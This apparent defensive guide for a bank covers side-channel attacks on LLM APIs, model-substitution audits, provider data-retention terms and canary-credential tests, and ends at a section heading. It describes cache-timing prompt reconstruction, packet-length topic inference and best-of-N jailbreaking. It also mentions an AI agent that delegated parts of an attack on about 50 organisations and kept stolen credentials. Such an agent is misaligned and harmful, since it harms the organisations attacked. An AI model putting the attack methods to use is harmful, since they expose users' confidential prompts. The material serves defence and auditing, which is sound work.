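In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and timed the reply. They collected 250 such times, and 250 more for entirely new prompts, and compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test compares the share of prompts in each set that have received a reply by a given moment, and measures the gap where it is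 largest. If that happens at 0.4 seconds, when 80% of the repeated prompts but only 20% of the new ones have received a reply, the gap is 0.6. They reported caching only if chance would produce such a large gap less than once in 100 million tests.

Timing tests detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and 7 of those shared a cache between unrelated customers. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embeddings interface. The chat models tested at OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation stated. A negative result is weaker evidence of no caching, because DeepSeek's replies showed no timing difference even though DeepSeek reported using cached tokens.

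Gu and colleagues told the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or documenting their policies.

### From confirming a guess to reading a prompt

Gu and colleagues could not extract unknown prompts one token at a time. In the example above, one more cached token saves 0.0001 seconds, far less than the normal variation in response times over the internet. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess in the cache, which makes later attempts fast whether or not the guess was right.

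PromptPeek, an attack that Wu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, also relies on scheduling. Zhou and colleagues explain that it reconstructs other users' prompts by exploiting shared caches and scheduling rules in serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang. If a server prioritizes partly cached prompts, an attacker can send many guesses together and see which one the server answers first. The order of the replies can be easier to interpret than a tiny timing difference. The attack needs a shared cache, so it would not work across tenants at a provider that keeps their caches separate.

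Guessing a missing field in a known template is easier than reconstructing free text. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes an attacker who knows a template containing a field such as "Customer name" and has an LLM propose candidates for it. If the bank's template were public and 2,000 names were plausible, the attacker would need at most 2,000 correct measurements. The bank can make this harder by putting a random string at the start of each confidential prompt, but those prompts then no longer benefit from caching.

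### How a router can undo the separation

A later audit, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), found that the providers' fixes can fail when customers connect through a router. It tested three providers directly and through OpenRouter in November and December 2025, using prompts of 4,096 tokens.

| Connection | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, different accounts | No sharing detected | No sharing detected | No sharing detected |
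| OpenRouter's own provider accounts | Cache hits in 100% of tests | Clear timing difference | Cache hits in 4.8% of tests |
| OpenRouter with each customer's own provider key | No sharing detected | No sharing detected | No sharing detected |

OpenRouter normally sends requests through its own accounts, so a provider treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation. Groq and OpenAI also report the number of cached tokens with each answer, so an attacker doesn't need to measure response times. The 4.8% for OpenAI is well below Fahey's 50% threshold for a detection, but the prompts were random, so even a few cache hits between accounts suggest some sharing.

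Fahey tested one model per provider, and any of these companies may have changed its systems since. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey received no further response. A bank that uses a router can avoid the problem by supplying its own provider key, but it then has to manage an account with each provider.

### What separate caches cost

Turning caching off completely would be expensive. Fahey notes that OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input tokens on its GPT-5 models. If 4,000 of a prompt's 5,000 tokens come from the cache, the bank pays the price of 1,400 uncached tokens. Without caching, it would pay 3.6 times as much for the same prompt.

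Separate caches for each customer keep most of the benefit of caching for the bank, because its employees' prompts all begin with the same instructions. Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit providers keep. Gu and colleagues expect them to keep much of it, since unrelated users seldom send long prompts with the same beginning. According to *CachePrune* (2026), separation removes most of the efficiency gains. The loss depends on the traffic, and is larger for a provider whose customers all use the same public templates than for one whose customers write their own.

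*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes SafeKV, a compromise that keeps each new block of cached text private until a classifier approves it as harmless to share. The classifier runs in the background, so users don't wait for it. Zhou and colleagues report that SafeKV stopped over 94% of timing attacks in tests. It also removed up to 40.58% of the delay that full separation adds, and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests.

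A bank would care about both the remaining 6% and which text the classifier flags as sensitive. The classifier could easily recognise an account number but miss a customer's chess title, as redaction tools do. For confidential work, a separate cache is safer because it doesn't depend on identifying the sensitive text.

The bank faces the same choice if it runs its own LLM for several departments. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) notes that vLLM has offered cache salts since version 0.9. A cache salt is an extra value attached to each request, and only requests with the same salt can share cached text. The bank could give investigators and complaint handlers different salts.

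A provider can also keep a shared cache but delay cached replies until they take as long as uncached ones. The provider still saves computation, but customers no longer get faster replies.

### How packet sizes reveal words

Most chat services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the letters but adds only a fixed number of bytes, so an eavesdropper can work out the length of a packet's contents from its size. For example, if each packet carries 100 bytes besides the token, the reply "Your card was blocked" produces packets of 104, 105, 104 and 108 bytes, because its tokens are 4, 5, 4 and 8 characters long, including spaces. Some services resend the whole answer so far with each new token. The packets are then 104, 109, 113 and 121 bytes, and subtracting each size from the next gives the same lengths.

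The same sequence of lengths can fit many sentences. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) give the example "She has a ____ and a ____", where the blanks are a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. At least 880 nouns fit the first blank and 905 fit the second, which makes 796,400 combinations. To choose among them, the researchers trained an LLM to turn sequences of lengths into text, using the previous sentence as context. They trained it on sample answers from the targeted assistant because assistants often repeat stock phrases.

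The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 55%. Weiss and colleagues examined 16 services and found that 11 were vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude. The attack can also expose the prompt, because an answer often repeats or implies the question.

### Recognising a topic in encrypted traffic

After Weiss and colleagues reported their attack, Cloudflare began adding random characters to each packet from its AI service. Some other providers send tokens in groups, though probably to send fewer messages rather than for security. Even so, traffic patterns can reveal what a conversation is about. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a study by two Microsoft researchers, tested whether a single topic, the legality of money laundering, could be detected in traffic from 28 models. The researchers wrote 100 versions of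 a question about it, sent each one 100 times and mixed the traffic with that from 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on packet sizes and the intervals between packets.

The best classifier scored over 97% for 17 models, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 100%. Scores were 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models. The attack worked on some models that send several tokens at a time, including two of Alibaba's that send about 4.4 tokens at a time.

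McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that, if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms for 17 models. This estimate is fragile because a single false alarm among the roughly 2,300 unrelated test questions would change it sharply. For four of the models, projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to find half of the conversations, which is the drop that one false alarm would produce. When the eavesdropper tries to find only 20%, one false alarm would have cut precision to about 4.5%. The experiment is good evidence that topics leak, but it was too small to show that mass surveillance would be accurate. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, although they expect attackers with more data to do better.

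The researchers told the providers about the attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

### Padding, batching and waiting for the full answer

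According to Paganini's *AI chat privacy at risk*, OpenAI and Microsoft now add a field of random text to each streamed packet, and Mistral has a similar field. McDonald and Bar Or tested this defence and two others on GPT-4o mini, where defences worked less well than on most other models.

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
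| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

The scores are still high, but McDonald and Bar Or consider Microsoft's padding enough to make current attacks impractical. For most other models, sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk. Random padding hides packet sizes better than it hides timing. Padding every packet to the same size and sending packets at fixed intervals would protect more, but would use more bandwidth and slow the answer.

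Speculative decoding can leak information through timing. The server quickly guesses several tokens and has the LLM check them together, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts than unusual text. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an eavesdropper used these bursts to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Accuracy was over 75% for all four speculative decoding methods tested, compared with 2% for random guessing. When the models' answers were more random, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%. Identifying one of 50 known prompts is much easier than reading an unknown one.

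The bank can remove most of these patterns itself by asking the provider for the whole answer at once. A 400-token answer at 50 tokens a second would then appear after eight seconds instead of starting almost immediately, but that delay is worth accepting for a confidential complaint. An observer could still see the total size and time, which can reveal a little, such as whether the answer was a short refusal or a long explanation.

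### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

An eavesdropper can also store encrypted traffic, hoping to decrypt it later. When two computers open a secure web connection, they use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, then encrypt the data with that key. Anyone who records the whole exchange and later breaks the key agreement can recover the key and read the prompts and answers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a US National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose.

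On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which rely on different mathematics. They don't name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

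Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now, and their critical systems earlier. Three days before the statement, the NSA (2026) had advised owners of US national security systems to speed up the same move. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations in general to make the move as soon as possible.

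The joint statement does not establish whether anyone can decrypt inference traffic recorded today. But neither a later upgrade nor zero data retention will protect copies that an eavesdropper already has. If a complaint must stay confidential for ten years, its encryption has to hold for ten years after the bank sends it. The bank should ask its provider when post-quantum connections will be available and use them for its most sensitive prompts first. If it uses a router, it needs post-quantum connections on both sides of the router.

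### Testing whether the provider runs the promised model

Service integrity means that the provider runs the contracted model and bills correctly. Providers have a financial reason to quantise a model, which means storing its weights less precisely, because it then needs less hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but only 35 gigabytes at half a byte. Quantisation can change the model's answers, as can software errors or wrong settings.

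One odd answer proves little, because LLMs choose tokens partly at random. A two-sample test compares many answers from the provider with many from a trusted copy of the model. Suppose the trusted copy answers a question with "approve" half the time and "refuse" half the time, and the provider's model answers "approve" 80% of the time. Count two answers as similar (1) if they match and different (0) if they don't:

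- Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
- Two from the provider match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- One from each match with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

The test adds the first two numbers and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.18. Identical distributions would give 0. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates the result. For longer texts, the auditor can measure similarity as the share of positions where two answers have the same character.

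Gao and colleagues developed this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). In mid-2024, they used it to audit nine providers of four Llama models, whose weights are public. The audit covered 31 endpoints, each a model offered by one provider. At 11 of them, the answers differed from those of Meta's original weights. The audit doesn't show why, so a difference doesn't establish that a provider was dishonest. Zhou and colleagues report that, with about ten samples per prompt, the test detected known alterations with a median probability of 77.4%, so some of the 20 endpoints that passed may also have differed.

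Newer tests use the trusted copy more efficiently. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues that takes a single answer to each prompt from the provider and typically 100 from the trusted copy. It ranks them all by the probability the trusted copy assigns to a token in each. If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so repeatedly landing near the top or bottom over many prompts shows that they differ. *DiFR*'s own test uses a shared seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. With the same seed, the trusted copy should produce nearly the same tokens as the provider, so the auditor can check individual answers, but the provider has to cooperate.

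The bank has no trusted copy of a closed model. It can compare the provider's answers with earlier ones to detect changes, but this would not reveal a cheaper model substituted from the start. If the bank buys through a router, it can use the provider's direct interface as the reference. Fingerprinting can catch a cruder substitution. Zhou and colleagues cite LLMmap, a tool that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight questions.

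A dishonest provider could recognise the tests and send only those to the right model. The bank should therefore mix test prompts with ordinary traffic and repeat them over time. Audits from 2024 are weak evidence of how a provider runs its current models.

### Checking the bill

If the provider publishes the model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, the bank can count the visible tokens itself. Hidden reasoning tokens are harder to check, and Zhou and colleagues note that reasoning models often produce more than ten times as many of them as visible tokens. At $10 per million tokens, an answer with 300 visible tokens and 3,000 hidden ones should cost 3.3 cents. If the provider overstated the hidden tokens by 20%, the bank would pay an extra 0.6 cents per answer, or $60 a day at 10,000 questions a day, and the answers would not reveal the overcharge.

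The CoIn system lets customers check hidden-token counts. The provider commits to a fingerprint of every hidden token, and an auditor checks the number of fingerprints and whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of false counts in tests, but it only works if the provider adopts it. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference also need the provider's cooperation. If the provider offers neither, the bank can record the hidden-token count for a fixed set of questions and ask the provider about sudden increases.

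### Which leaks affect a fraud scorer

| Leak or fault | Purchased fraud score | LLM that returns embeddings | LLM that writes text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared KV cache | No | Yes, in some designs | Yes |
| Sizes of streamed packets | No | No | Yes |
| Recorded traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substituted model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overstated hidden tokens | No | No | Yes, with reasoning models |

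Cache-timing attacks, unlike packet-length attacks, don't depend on token-by-token output. The embedding interfaces at OpenAI and Azure leaked information through their caches even though they generate no text. A set of decision trees has no KV cache, but a scoring company might still keep recently used customer histories in faster memory. The bank should therefore ask whether response times could reveal that a card had been active elsewhere.

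Model substitution is easier to detect in a fraud scorer built from decision trees, because the trees give the same score whenever the features are the same. The bank can send the supplier the same set of invented payments every week and check that the scores match exactly. If the supplier calculates features from stored history, it has to keep the history of these test cards unchanged. A different score then means the supplier has changed the model or the way it prepares the data, and the bank can ask which.

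## What contracts, court orders and regulations say about retained data

Although test payments can reveal that a supplier has changed its model, the bank cannot tell from a model's answers whether a provider has kept a copy of a prompt, so it relies on its contract and the law.

### The terms that decide what happens to a prompt

Suppose an analyst sends Keller's complaint to OpenAI through an ordinary business account for its programming interface (API). OpenAI has not trained models on API data since March 2023 unless the customer agrees. However, its abuse-monitoring logs, which it uses to find customers who break its rules, may contain prompts and responses. OpenAI normally keeps these logs for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

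Some features also store application state, OpenAI's term for data a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file. The Modified Abuse Monitoring control removes customers' text from the logs but does not affect application state. ZDR also removes the text from the logs, and it overrides any developer instruction to store a response. Customers need OpenAI's approval for either control.

A contract should also specify who may read stored text. A ban on human review applies only to employees, so the provider's software may still scan every prompt.

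A provider can store data in one region and run the model in another. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but runs models in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a British bank chose storage in the UK, OpenAI could still process its prompts elsewhere. Regional service costs 10% more for newer models. It doesn't cover account data, usage statistics or the templates that define an answer's format, so developers should keep customers' names out of those templates.

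Subcontractors may also handle the text. OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare so that requests to its US and European addresses are decrypted in the chosen region. The encrypted connection therefore ends at Cloudflare's service, and the bank needs to know about every subcontractor that handles the text.

Some providers let customers supply their own encryption keys. According to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, the customer creates a key in its own cloud account, Anthropic uses it to encrypt certain stored data, and the cloud company's audit log records each use. The bank can check that log and cut off access. But the provider's systems can use the key while the service is running, so this protects the data much less than homomorphic encryption does, where only the bank can decrypt.

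### What zero data retention leaves out

ZDR covers simple exchanges in which the bank sends a prompt and gets an answer. It usually doesn't cover features that need to store data. The terms below come from OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

| Feature | Anthropic, with ZDR | OpenAI, with ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | Covered | Covered |
| Prompt caching | Covered; cache stays in memory until it expires | Covered, but encrypted cache data may stay on the server for up to 24 hours |
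| Batches of requests answered later | Not covered; 29 days | Not covered; until the customer deletes them |
| Uploaded files | Not covered; until deletion or a set expiry date | Not covered; until deletion or a set expiry date |
| Agents hosted by the provider | Not covered; until the customer deletes the transcripts | Not covered; until the customer deletes the data |

OpenAI's ZDR also excludes fine-tuning and its hosted document stores, but covers the interface that computes embeddings. The bank could therefore use OpenAI to compute embeddings for its rulebook and keep the document store on its own servers. Mistral's *Zero data retention* similarly limits ZDR to calls that don't need to store anything after the answer.

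A developer can easily use a feature that ZDR doesn't cover by accident, because Anthropic doesn't generally block a ZDR customer's requests for excluded features. Under a separate arrangement for US health data, most such requests return an error. Upgrading a tool can also end its ZDR coverage. Anthropic's older web search tool qualifies for ZDR, but versions since February 2026 don't by default, because they run code to filter the results. The bank's gateway should block every feature that the bank has not approved.

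ZDR also depends on which product staff use. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation account, and it doesn't cover the chat interfaces of the Team and Enterprise plans or Claude for Excel. A complaint that an analyst pastes into one of those chat interfaces may therefore have less protection than one handled by the bank's own assistant.

Providers may keep some data even from covered requests. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation as a possible violation, the company may keep it for up to two years. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and for the reports US law requires.

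The two-year exception matters more if the system often flags innocent text. If it wrongly flagged one prompt in 10,000 and the bank sent 10,000 a day, Anthropic could be holding about 730 of the bank's conversations after two years. The bank's rate of false flags could be higher than average, because complaints about fraud often quote the fraudsters.

ZDR also doesn't cover the bank's own records. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, it has no effect on application logs, traces, chat histories or retrieval indexes that customers keep themselves.

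### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The rule now covers versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. A ZDR customer who wanted to use one had to turn on retention for a workspace, a separate section of its account, but could keep ZDR for its other workspaces.

Anthropic has since changed its description of when employees may read the stored text. The June version, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, let employees access conversations only if they were flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. The current version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, gives a flag for "potential harm" only as an example of when human review can occur. Both versions limit review to a small group of approved people and say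 that every access is recorded in a tamper-proof log. The June version also described tools that stop reviewers from copying or exporting text, but the current one doesn't mention them. Anthropic may still use those tools, but a customer who wants that protection should have it in the contract.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* links to an earlier report that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 over the same concern.

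OpenAI publicly took the opposite position. On 19 August, it promised to keep offering ZDR for its most advanced models and previewed a new way to monitor them. A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let customers hold the required data themselves.

Anthropic announced that plan on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many companies, especially in regulated industries, had found retention difficult. When another company holds confidential data, there are more contracts to update and more customers to notify. Some rules also restrict who may see information such as privileged legal documents, so even a justified review by an outsider could be a problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports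 that eight members of a risk group for large US financial institutions spent months working with Anthropic on who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data.

Under EFS, prompts and answers are stored in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or signs that someone is using stolen credentials. Any warning goes to the customer's staff, who investigate it. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays the cloud company for storage and data transfer.

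Until EFS was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1, so it was evidently willing to do without 30 days of data from them for a few months. The data may still have had value, but the decision suggests that Anthropic considered the risk from established businesses tolerable for a while.

### What became available in November

EFS reached its first customers in late November. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that businesses could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. EFS was in public beta and still limited to eligible organisations.

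*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists four ways to use the monitoring: Anthropic's own platform, the version of that platform on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's chat product for businesses, is not on the list, although the company had included it in its September plans. On Bedrock and in the version that Google manages, the cloud company operates the monitoring and the data stay within its systems.

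When the monitoring finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a record called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team can load these records into the software it already uses to track alerts, then look up the conversations in its own storage. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's nor the cloud company's staff can read the conversations, and that Anthropic keeps no copy once they reach the customer's storage.

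In Anthropic's documentation, "not stored" under EFS means not stored by Anthropic, so the bank still has a copy to protect. Under EFS, the batch interface also rejects new jobs, Anthropic's hosted agents don't run, and a customer that uses its own encryption key can't get answers in a guaranteed format from the models that the 30-day rule covers. The two-year exception for flagged conversations refers to ZDR in general and doesn't distinguish EFS from the older arrangement. That seems hard to reconcile with a system in which Anthropic keeps no copy, so the bank should ask Anthropic for a written answer.

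### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's earlier checks for ZDR customers examined each exchange separately. The new system looks for patterns across related exchanges, and OpenAI receives only a signal that gives the type of activity. Even after an alert, its staff don't see the text unless the customer chooses to share it for an appeal.

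OpenAI began to roll the system out on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Convective, a consultancy, outlines the steps from OpenAI's implementation guide:

1. A safety classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage.
3. The record expires after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
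4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location. If the customer has added its own key, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.
5. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI sees the category and severity of the alert.

So both companies' arrangements can leave 30-day records in the customer's storage. The main difference in the published descriptions is that OpenAI's system stores only the exchanges it selects, while EFS stores the customer's traffic more generally.

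OpenAI's promise of ZDR also has conditions. Its current terms allow it to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, with advance written notice. It can then keep the customer's text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, with no human review unless the law requires it. It can instead keep text that its classifiers flag, and let employees read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies in August, and the contrast was accurate for most customers at the time. But a bank that signs with OpenAI to avoid retention is still agreeing to a contract that permits it under these conditions.

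### Whether monitoring needs the text

Providers justify keeping data by pointing to attacks that look harmless or unsuccessful when each request is examined alone. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. A system that deletes each request immediately cannot link the variations. Pogorelec cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent delegated parts of an attack on about 50 organisations to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

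Such monitoring can also protect the customer. If a thief used the bank's API key at night to plan an attack, each request might pass every check, but the change in how the account was used would stand out.

These examples are good evidence that a provider has to keep some record, but they don't establish that it needs the full text, or needs it for 30 days. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says the companies agree on using signals derived from the text but disagree about how much original content an investigator also needs and who should hold it. A count of refused requests per account might catch best-of-N attacks without the provider storing any prompts. It would be much less useful for judging whether a series of questions about software flaws came from a criminal or from the bank's own security team.

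Customers object that a copy can leak wherever it is stored. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, argues that moving a mandatory copy to the customer's cloud is different from abolishing it. At 10,000 questions a day, 3,000 tokens each and about four bytes per token, 30 days of the bank's traffic would take up only 3.6 gigabytes, so storage would cost little. But those 300,000 conversations would put complaints, account details and internal questions in one place, making an attractive target.

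The monitoring software also has to decrypt the text to read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that hiding data from a provider's employees is different from hiding it from the provider's systems, and that neither company had published an independent audit of its design when the article appeared. OpenAI has since released a technical paper on its system, but a company's own description doesn't replace an audit. Neither arrangement by itself gives the bank the kind of attestation report that confidential computing provides.

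Customer-held storage is better for the bank than provider-held storage if the bank's cloud security is good, because its own staff control access and investigate the alerts. Using a less capable model with ordinary ZDR avoids the extra copy, and that model may be good enough for drafting replies to complaints.

### When a court orders a provider to keep data

A court can order a company to keep data that it promised to delete. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and it later argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations could contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Her order applied even where users had asked for deletion or privacy laws required it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

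The order covered ordinary API customers as well as home users of ChatGPT. If a bank had a standard account, OpenAI would have had to keep its data indefinitely instead of for 30 days, even though the bank's contract had not changed. OpenAI told customers that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with ZDR. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had never had the ZDR customers' data. ZDR therefore protected them better than a promise to delete after 30 days would have.

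OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an order Wang signed on 9 October, but it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI has said the sample contains no conversations from its business products or its API. Restrictions on who may see the sample reduce the risk to the people in it, but someone like Keller would still be identifiable from her chess title after her name was removed.

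Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has addressed whether someone suing them could obtain logs in a customer's own cloud storage. US procedural rules let a party demand documents that its opponent possesses or controls, and a provider whose software can read the logs might count as controlling them. The rules also allow subpoenas to third parties, including banks. A bank that holds the logs itself would at least receive such a demand directly and could contest it. It would also have to search the logs, and stop deleting them, if they were relevant to a lawsuit of its own.

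### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in payment records and prompts. It distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, who handles them on the controller's behalf. The bank is normally the controller, and the company that runs its LLM or sells it fraud scores is often a processor.

Under Article 28, a processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, needs permission to use subcontractors, and must delete or return the data when the service ends. The processor must tell the bank about any breach without undue delay. The bank must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

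These roles are hard to apply to safety monitoring. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for its API. But a processor that decides why to use personal data becomes a controller for that use, and a provider that keeps prompts to protect the public from cyberattacks arguably has its own purpose. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* calls retention by providers awkward to approve under the GDPR. Storing the data in the bank's own cloud makes access easier to control, but the bank then has to justify keeping it for 30 days and include it when a customer asks for a copy of their records.

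The GDPR can also apply to a model's weights. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it is insignificant. Membership inference and extraction tests therefore provide legal as well as technical evidence, for both fraud scorers and fine-tuned LLMs.

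The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks' contracts with technology suppliers to state where the supplier stores and processes data. Contracts for critical or important functions must also give the bank and its supervisors the right to inspect the supplier.

### The EU AI Act and NIST's guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, output or performance. It covers poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment EU lawmakers agreed on in May 2026, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring. Because the date has moved once, the bank should check the current official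 text before planning around it.

The Act classifies the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk but expressly exempts the detection of financial fraud, so the bank's fraud model falls outside Article 15. An assistant that drafts replies to complaints probably does too. Article 15 would cover a model that decides on loans, and the bank would have to keep that model's automatic logs for at least six months. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure those models, but do not limit how long the developers may keep customers' prompts.

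The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance, including Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks. A 2024 supplement to NIST's general framework for managing AI risks covers generative AI, including privacy and information security. In August 2025, NIST began work on sets of security controls for particular uses, with separate sets for predictive models, generative models and agents. A bank can require a supplier by contract to follow any of this guidance, but following it does not prove that the supplier's system withstands adaptive attacks.

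All these rules leave gaps. The GDPR doesn't protect business secrets that contain no personal data, such as the bank's fraud thresholds, so they depend mainly on contracts and trade-secret law for protection. None of the rules lets a customer directly observe a deletion. An inspector can review a provider's settings and sample its servers on a given day, but could easily miss a copy in a debugging log or at a subcontractor. The bank can look for such copies by planting canary credentials in its prompts.

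## Field tests with planted credentials at inference providers

A canary credential works as an alarm because only one prompt contains it. If a stranger tries to use it, a person or program must have read that prompt or a copy of it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a large test of this kind by the security company Dragos, where HD Moore is chief research officer. Between July and November 2026, the team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services.

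Each prompt contained unique secrets, such as links, host names, passwords and keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the AWS keys were real, but they opened only empty accounts that logged every action. Dragos could therefore match each attempt to use a secret to the prompt, model, router and privacy setting involved.

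Lucky guesses can't explain such attempts if the secrets are long enough. A link that ends in 16 random hexadecimal digits has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible endings. Even with two million of these links in use, a random guess would match one about once in nine trillion tries.

### Tracing the companies behind a request

A customer who sends a prompt to a router usually sees only the router's address. To find the companies behind it, Dragos added a link to an image on its own server. Any system that fetched the image revealed its internet address and the time of the fetch. The team also sent slightly faulty requests. If a router passes such a request to a reseller, which passes it to a host, the host returns an error, and the reseller and then the router each wrap it in their own message. The customer can then trace the request from router to host by reading the nested messages from the outermost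 inward.

Moore compares the method to traceroute, a tool that lists the machines an internet packet passes through. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. Every company on a route can read the whole prompt and answer, so a bank that uses a route with an unidentified system can't know everyone who can read its data.

### Theft at three hosting providers

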